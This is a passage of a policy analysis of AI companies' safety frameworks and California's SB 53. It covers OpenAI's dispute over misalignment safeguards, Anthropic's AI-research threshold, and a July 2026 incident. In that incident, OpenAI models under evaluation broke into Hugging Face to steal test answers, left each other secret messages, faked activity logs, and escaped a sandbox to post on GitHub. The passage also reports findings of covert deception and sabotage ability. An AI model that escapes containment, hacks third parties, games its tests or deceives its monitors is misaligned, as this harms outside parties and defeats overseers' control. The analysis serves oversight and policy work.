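OpenAI held that a model had to pass all three tests to be rated High, but that passing them was not enough, partly because the simulated networks were tidier and less well defended than real ones. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios it was given by Irregular, an outside security company. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached High, but treated it as High as a precaution because it couldn't rule this out.

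OpenAI's acceptance of the High label is the best evidence that it was not using its labels to avoid duties. It could have defended a lower rating by pointing to the weaknesses of its tests. To guard against misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required people who often used the riskier functions to verify their identity. Testers spent more than 3,500 hours trying to defeat the part of the monitoring system that judges whether a request is dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) records that the company applied the High label again a month later, to a general-purpose model.

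### Two readings of one table

The dispute was about safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A table in the Preparedness Framework lists the requirements for each threshold, with one column for risks and another for safeguards.

For High cybersecurity capability, the risk column describes two dangers: attackers could carry out existing kinds of attack on a much larger scale, and a model could get past the technical controls OpenAI uses to contain and monitor it. The second danger arises only "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The safeguards column requires safeguards against misuse for external deployment and against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning widespread use by OpenAI's own staff.

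When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it had only part of this protection in place. It had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for about five months, but only after the fact. OpenAI conceded in the system card that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document where it has to justify its protections. So whether OpenAI had followed its framework depended mainly on whether the misalignment requirement applied to GPT-5.3-Codex.

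OpenAI wrote in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity needed these safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when High capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it would clarify this in future versions.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The group interprets the framework as requiring misalignment safeguards for any model labeled High once staff use it widely. OpenAI interprets it as requiring them only if the model also has long-range autonomy, which narrows the rule much as changing "or" to "and" narrowed SB 1047.

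The safeguards column supports the Midas Project's reading. The column's misalignment requirement already includes a condition, large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could easily have added autonomy as another condition if it had meant to.

OpenAI's reading relies on the connection between the two columns. The framework describes the safeguards as "risk-specific" and directs staff to work out how a risk could arise before choosing protections against it. The misalignment safeguards are clearly meant for the second danger, a model escaping OpenAI's controls, which OpenAI described as also involving autonomy. If a model can't act alone for long enough to create that danger, the safeguards may be unnecessary. This is a reasonable argument about the purpose of the requirement, but it involves moving a condition from one column to the other.

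A separate table on long-range autonomy probably helps OpenAI slightly but doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI wrote there that it would require a "misalignment" safeguards report for any model with High or Critical capabilities in any of the three areas. Taken literally, this covers every High model, but that would include a model rated High only in biology, for which the main table requires no misalignment safeguards. The sentence also appears under the heading "Potential response", so it may apply only after OpenAI has found long-range autonomy.

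An appendix to the framework is much harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists five kinds of claim that OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", and the suggested evidence is that the model fails tests of long-range autonomy. If a lack of autonomy exempted a model from the requirement, there would be no reason to list it as a way of meeting the requirement. The appendix makes more sense if the requirement covers every widely used model rated High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI can meet it by showing that a particular model can't act alone.

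The Midas Project therefore has the better reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, went further and found no ambiguity. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article setting out the Midas Project's case, that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. Their conclusion seems too strong, because the risk column gives OpenAI's reading some support.

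If the appendix is taken at face value, the two sides also disagreed less than they seemed to. OpenAI might have complied by arguing in a Safeguards Report that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy and having its Safety Advisory Group approve the argument. It is unclear how strong that argument needed to be, because the safeguards only have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called this standard "super vague" in April 2025, before the dispute.

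### Whether the model lacked autonomy

OpenAI's reading helps it only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks on a computer's command line.

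The other evidence is mixed. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI wrote that the network simulations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But a model can work for a long time without being able to plan and complete a serious attack alone, and GPT-5.3-Codex's failure on Irregular's scenarios suggests that it could not yet do that reliably.

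OpenAI was less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It applied the High label for hacking because it could not rule out High capability, but it did not require misalignment safeguards because it did "not yet have evidence" of long-range autonomy. With the same caution, it would have treated weak proxy tests for autonomy as a reason to add safeguards. The two abilities also overlap, because a model can reach High by automating a cyber operation from start to finish. If OpenAI couldn't rule that out, it is hard to see how it could be confident that the model lacked the autonomy to carry out an attack.

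OpenAI can reply that its thresholds would be meaningless if it treated every unproven ability as present, and that it had some evidence that the model was well behaved. Its internal monitoring suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found low but nonzero rates of covert deception. Apollo also found that the model was much better than its predecessors at sabotaging AI research when told to. It warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on a model's inability to do harm.

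The timing of OpenAI's narrower reading looks bad. OpenAI had predicted in November 2025 that a model would soon reach High, so it had time to clarify the requirement, but it announced the reading in the same document that announced the model's release. The reading also excused it from a requirement it was not ready to meet. However, OpenAI itself published the unfavorable facts, including its weak monitoring and lack of good autonomy tests. No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI privately accepted that the requirement applied. The reading was disputed and weak, but the evidence does not establish that OpenAI adopted it in bad faith.

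### The duty to follow a published framework

Before 2026, breaking a safety framework would mainly have damaged a company's reputation. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, legally requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex five weeks after the law took effect.

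The law sets few minimum standards for the framework, so a company's legal duties depend largely on what it has chosen to promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that this would make a violation "especially embarrassing". A company can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days of a material change. OpenAI could therefore have lawfully added the autonomy condition before it released the model. A court would have to decide whether the note in the system card explained the existing text or tried to change it.

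SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks, but it makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An ambiguous framework makes that exception easier to use. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. If courts accepted any plausible reading of a framework, companies would have a reason to write vague ones.

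OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation, so it could have looked into the complaint without the public knowing.

It is also unclear whether the Preparedness Framework was the document that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow in February. Nolan's article treated the framework's commitments as legally binding. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as its framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework remains a statement of OpenAI's own approach, including practices beyond what the law requires.

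The Frontier Governance Framework describes Tier 2 and Tier 3 cyber capabilities in words very similar to those the Preparedness Framework uses for High and Critical, respectively. But neither tier triggers specific safeguards. OpenAI commits instead to "appropriate" measures that reduce risk to an acceptable level. The February dispute could not recur under this text, because it attaches no misalignment requirement to a cybersecurity tier.

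Anthropic also has one framework for complying with SB 53 and a separate voluntary policy. A fair reason for separating them is that companies might stop making ambitious promises if they could be fined for breaking any. But the separation also lets companies keep their more specific promises in the document with less legal force. Gallagher criticises Anthropic for this, describing its compliance framework as much thinner than its voluntary policy. OpenAI's new document does keep the practice that counted most in the company's favour, which is to treat a model as over a threshold when the company can't rule this out.

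### The unfinished rewrite

The dispute revived in July 2026, after OpenAI models hacked another company during a test. Johnston argued that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the misalignment safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). The incident doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, because it involved different, newer models, but it undermines using the same excuse for them.

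Critics also thought the models had reached Critical, the level at which the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified strong enough safeguards. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Johnston conceded that the models may not have met the first criterion, since the flaws they used may not have been of the most severe kind. But the second criterion has no severity requirement, and a model needs to meet only one of the two.

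*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also made continuous monitoring mandatory when it uses reinforcement learning to train its most capable models. The new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing required. That 20% is a rough estimate of how much computing a company can save if a requirement for internal monitoring does not apply to its model.

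On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. When OpenAI wrote its 2025 framework, it expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but the update was still unfinished. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said that the company was still working on a framework to codify such practices.

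In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described alignment tests and close monitoring as part of how the company deploys models internally. If OpenAI makes these mandatory for every model its staff use, the requirement will no longer depend on whether a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. There is no clear public sign that OpenAI had published the rewritten framework by early December 2026, or settled the wording it called ambiguous in February.

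## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

OpenAI's critics disputed the meaning of one version of its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has rewritten a comparable threshold several times, and in November 2026 it announced that it had crossed that threshold. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If better models help build still better ones, every other dangerous ability could arrive before anyone has prepared for it.

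### The wording from 2023 to 2026

The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework first published in September 2023. The first version paired capability levels with safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

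In March 2025, version 2.1 split the policy's AI research threshold in two. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. The higher one was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", where effective scaling is the combined growth of computing and algorithmic efficiency. Once a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced those risks.

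On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it had already promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that day. Anthropic was therefore doing much of what AI R&D-4 required without conceding that the model had reached it.

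Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The test for acceleration was now whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, that April, Anthropic specified the first meaning and said that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance. The next two versions did not change the substance of the research threshold. Version 3.2 did let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports.

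Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the current version in November. A company using it can meet the threshold in either of two ways:

- Its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than five times the cost.
- It will "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and a continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

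The baseline for the second route is both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three model generations.

### How much help doubles progress

In the policy's example of the doubling, developers normally triple both the computing they use and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, so effective scale grows ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. To meet the threshold, a company would have to achieve that 81-fold growth in one year.

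If computing still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to supply the other factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, arrives at a similar figure of two to three times the usual rate. Researchers also need computing for experiments, so faster work alone does not speed up discovery by the same factor. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

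√(labour × experimental computing)

If experimental computing stays the same, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find as research speeds up. She guesses that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must now be making researchers about ten times as productive, though she calls this figure very uncertain.

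Anthropic's clarification in version 3.1 was fair, since the original sentence was about compressing progress. But the clarified threshold was much harder to reach than the one some readers had understood, because a company could double its researchers' productivity long before it doubled the rate of progress.

### What the threshold triggers

At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. It also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats from insiders, including AI systems. It plans for its internal testers to become better at getting past its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try. It will report on all of this, subject to review by at least one outside party.

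These are serious measures, but few of them depend on crossing the threshold. According to a footnote, the list summarises commitments made elsewhere and does not indicate "any separate or additional plans". Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. Many of its goals are also in a published roadmap, where it describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments.

The policy's stricter measures are recommendations for the whole industry. They include making a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", though it has promised to stay in line with them if it is confident other relevant developers are doing so.

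Anthropic's main reason for this change is that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that Anthropic also found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. The first reason explains why a company might drop a promise to act alone, but not why it would choose a particular threshold. The second is credible because Anthropic had admitted the same difficulty before it rewrote the policy.

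The rewrite also removed the entry-level research threshold, which Anthropic was finding hard to rule out. But a separate threshold now covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and Anthropic must describe that risk in its regular reports. Anthropic acknowledges in the current text that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured research thresholds.

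### Tests, surveys and lines of code

Anthropic first relied on tests of research tasks, which become useless once models do well on nearly all the tasks. *wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong post, cites an Anthropic system card reporting that all its AI research tests were close to that point. The card also reported heavy users' own estimates of how much AI multiplied their output. The median estimate was two times and the mean was above three. wunan doubted these estimates because earlier research had found that people overrate how much AI helps them.

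Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which rated the risk from automated research as very low, also relied on a staff survey. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, some of it gathered after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

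A controlled trial would be better than a survey, but these trials are becoming less reliable. When METR (2026) tried to compare programmers working with and without AI, more of them refused to take part because they did not want to work without it. Those who benefit most from AI are presumably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would understate its effect. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

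Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that this means researchers' effective output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with this estimate. An increase of that size would have met the productivity reading of the threshold, but it falls well short of Cotra's tenfold figure.

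The trend in capabilities is the measure closest to the policy's wording. It has the opposite weakness, since it shows acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. It also needs a baseline free of AI's influence. A comparison with 2025 understates the acceleration if AI was already helping that year, and overstates it if progress was unusually slow for other reasons.

### METR's assessment

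In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

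METR, an independent nonprofit, read the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from its figures, and concluded that the public report had understated the speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

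The same day, METR published a broader study, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. Between August and October, METR staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

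Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

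Those other factors complicate the comparison with the policy. METR measured against an average over 19 months, whereas the policy also requires a doubling of the fastest rate sustained without significant AI help. If Anthropic had sustained a faster rate than the average without such help, 1.9 times the average would be less than 1.9 times that faster rate. Cotra, who did not work on the study or see the redacted parts, nonetheless concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

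### What outsiders could not check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including algorithmic progress estimates and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason, since publishing a way to speed up AI research would add to the danger the threshold is meant to address. But a company would also want to withhold such information for commercial reasons, and readers can't tell which reason decided a given redaction.

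The terms of the November study were better than those of some earlier reviews, in that METR could at least tell readers when its findings depended on evidence they could not see. METR (2026) notes that Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's September summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another part of the August report, discloses that Anthropic could also have vetoed it. Anthropic made no redactions to that review.

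Access was also limited. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggested that Congress subpoena the full report.

### The declaration of 10 November

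Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn and disclosed its position in successive versions of a securities filing, which Zinner compares. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

On 10 November, five days after METR's study, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the company's expected pace.

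Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. It said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November.

### Moving the line or crossing it early

A sceptic can point to the February 2026 rewrite, in which Anthropic removed a threshold two weeks after admitting it was hard to rule out. By then it had also given up its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. In August it published the more reassuring half of a private estimate. The word "expect" in the policy leaves Anthropic further discretion, because the policy doesn't specify how confident the company must be or how far ahead it should look. A company that measured 1.97 in the summer and thought the pace was rising could have declared the threshold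 met then or waited for another model.

In Anthropic's defense, it used this discretion to declare early. The central estimate was 1.9, with a wide margin of error, so Anthropic could have argued that nobody had observed a doubling. Waiting for proof would have defeated the purpose of an early warning, since benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them. Anthropic also published its revisions and the reasons for them, so critics can compare the versions.

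The declaration is evidence against the charge that Anthropic shapes its threshold to avoid ever crossing it. It is weaker evidence of restraint, because the policy required no pause and most of the listed measures were already company plans. Anthropic also had reasons to disclose that were unrelated to its safety policy. Securities law penalises companies that mislead investors, METR had just published its estimate, and some investors may welcome news that a company's research is speeding up.

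The public record shows that Anthropic openly replaced a threshold it found hard to apply, attached weaker obligations to the new one, and then applied the new one sooner than the observed figures strictly required. This doesn't establish definitional gaming. Forecasts dated before each revision would show whether Anthropic expected to cross the old threshold when it removed it, but Anthropic redacted the forecasts METR saw.

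## The July 2026 hacking incident that California's law did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that they were trying to steal the answers to the test they were taking. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, but a state official concluded that this event did not qualify. California's legislature wrote the definition of a critical safety incident, unlike the disputed wording in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote.

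### Four kinds of incident

The law's definitions, also on Counsel Stack, list four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

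The break-in injured nobody, which rules out the first and third kinds. The second kind depends on the meaning of "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also be doing one of a few listed things, including carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading its developer's control. The July event fits both of those descriptions, so the drafters had this sort of conduct in mind, but the harm fell far short of the law's thresholds.

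The definition is not limited to released models, and a developer must state in its report whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The one doubtful case is a model still in training, because a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and an unfinished model may not have reached that number.

### The deception category

Only the fourth kind of incident requires no actual harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the event against each condition for that kind and concluded that OpenAI "arguably" had no duty to report. They couldn't tell from the facts public in July whether the models had deceived OpenAI or just used every available means to solve the task. They thought the exception for evaluations probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability,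 not to provoke deception. The hardest condition to meet was increased catastrophic risk, since an intrusion with limited costs and no injuries is far less severe than a mass disaster.

Later evidence makes the deception easier to establish. Investigators from METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported in late August that the AI agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faked logs are hard to see as anything but deception. Whether the incident met the condition about risk is still debatable, but that condition requires evidence of danger, not actual damage, and a model attacking an uninvolved company on its own initiative is some evidence of danger. The state's conclusion was reasonable when an official gave it on 10 August, but the later evidence weakens it.

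The law's exception for safety evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only to evaluations designed to bring out deception. If a model injured somebody during a hacking test, its developer would have to report the incident. Press accounts have made the law look clearer than it is. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, for example, reports that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running".

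KQED also describes the duty as limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, which leaves out deception. Legislative staff also omitted it from the background paper for an August hearing, Assembly Select Committee on Cybersecurity and Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Most of the public discussion therefore missed deception, the only category that might have applied.

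### How the harm requirement got in

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded a wider definition in July 2025. Legislators narrowed it that September, shortly before the final votes.

| Kind of incident | July 2025 bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights | Reportable even without harm | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
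| Catastrophic harm | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or damage to "rights in money or property" | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable unless an evaluation was designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |

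The July text would probably have covered the break-in. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair an intrusion, which is arguably damage to its property rights, and the faked logs would have counted without any finding about catastrophic risk. One September change widened the definition by halving the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe, but it did not affect this case.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed both the narrowing and the higher revenue threshold among the September concessions. It explained that certain categories now covered only incidents that "actually result in harm", but didn't identify who had asked for this. At the 11 September hearing, a witness from Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, attributed the final amendments to negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders, according to CalMatters' transcript,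 *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, went through the main changes but didn't mention the incident definition, and nobody asked about it. The Assembly passed the bill the next day.

Legislators had reason to foresee the problem. In July, committee staff had written that incident reporting should catch potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". They quoted the governor's expert working group, which had noted in a report that reporting systems in other fields collect "near misses". They also mentioned a study in which AI models losing at chess tried to hack their opponent. But none of this was a warning about the September wording, and it is unclear whether anyone gave one, perhaps in a letter to the committee.

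Supporters had presented the narrow definition as a virtue. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes Wiener's office calling the incidents "carefully defined" and a coalition of supporters calling them "tightly defined". Both passages still describe developers reporting to the attorney general, as in the July bill, so they seem to refer to the wider version.

A harm requirement can be defended because an injury is much easier to establish than a "loss of control", which the law doesn't define, and because without it an agency could receive too many reports of minor misbehaviour to handle. A spokesperson for the emergency services office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make "every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable.

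Arnold and Llerena's reply is stronger. If developers have to report only mass harm, the government will learn little that it wouldn't already know from the news. The deception category has a related fault. A developer has to judge how much an incident reveals about catastrophic risk before it knows whether to report it, but the reports are meant to gather that sort of information. Reporting more incidents would also be easy, because a report needs little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies.

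### A gap, not gaming

The break-in carried a risk that the legislature cared about, but nobody excluded it from the law to avoid a duty. OpenAI did not plan it, and no public evidence shows that the company designed its test around the definition or asked for the harm requirement in 2025. The Senate's list of the bill's opponents includes several technology trade groups but not OpenAI. The legislature chose to narrow the bill's text, and nobody seems to have foreseen how that would affect an event like this one.

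OpenAI's disclosure is also weak evidence against a charge of gaming. Hugging Face had already published an account of the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. It is unknown whether OpenAI would have come forward if Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion. Mission Local also cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI investigated and fixed its security failures.

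Voluntary disclosure still did some good. Anthropic's witness told legislators in August that OpenAI's announcement had prompted her company to search about 141,000 logs of its own tests. The company found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems, according to the hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). A report under SB 53 would not have directly prompted this search, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests.

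### The same words in three states

New York and Illinois, whose laws take effect in January 2027, define a critical safety incident the same way California does, according to Arnold and Llerena. A developer would therefore have no clear duty to report a similar break-in under those laws either. New York's 2025 bill set a reporting deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, but the deadline applies only to events that meet the definition. An amendment in California would close this gap only in California.

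### Proposals to close it

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. The same day, 15 state attorneys general warned OpenAI in a letter that it may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told the company to preserve its records and asked it to stop evaluations that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it controlled them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not sign the letter but has announced his own investigation.

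The laws the attorneys general cited do not depend on any definition of an AI incident, so the gap in SB 53 does not limit them, but they are less useful for giving the government early warning. The request to stop testing could also backfire, because developers use hacking evaluations to find out whether a model has become dangerous. OpenAI's witness told legislators on 10 August that the lesson was "safer testing and stronger defense, not less testing".

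At that hearing, Jonathan Snow of the emergency services office testified that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, thought the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn. OpenAI's witness would not legally classify the incident while the company was still investigating it.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and it wanted developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, meaning conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections against models getting around a developer's internal security.

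The word "could" is the most valuable part of this proposal because it removes the requirement of actual harm. Covering models in evaluation would change less, since the incident definition already applies to unreleased models. The proposal covers a narrow range of conduct, which closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, much as the 2013 review of bird flu proposals fitted the experiments that had caused that controversy. It would probably not cover another OpenAI model that, according to KQED, escaped its test environment and posted to the public website GitHub, because posting there need not expose confidential information. It also would not cover a model that disrupted another company's service without reading its data.

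Anthropic's incidents exposed a different gap: SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving non-frontier models, and one of the models involved was not a frontier model. Anthropic's witness raised the possibility of lowering the law's compute threshold. The company's models had also reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake, without breaking out of a test environment, so a rule that relied on deception or escape might miss these incidents too.

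Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, welcomed OpenAI's request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. But he found it "a little funny" that OpenAI presented itself as a supporter of SB 53, which it backed only after Governor Newsom signed it. Pranav Dixit of *Business Insider* pointed out that the company could advertise how well its unreleased models hack and then take credit for slowing them down. OpenAI may well have had that motive, but it doesn't affect whether the amendment would work.

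Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill, would have covered the incident. Newsom, who vetoed that bill, answered through a spokesperson that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Department of Technology's annual recommendations are of limited help with such updates, because they need only cover which models and developers the law applies to, not which incidents are reportable.

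OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, when it was already doubtful that an amendment could pass in time. As of early December 2026, there is no clear public sign that California has changed the definition.

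## Which rules resist reclassification

California learned that its definition of an incident was too narrow when a serious incident fell outside it. No drafter can foresee every case, but some triggers are harder to escape without reducing the danger, and some safeguards still work when the main trigger fails. AI rules mainly use three triggers: training compute, capability and developer size.

### Whether less compute still means less danger

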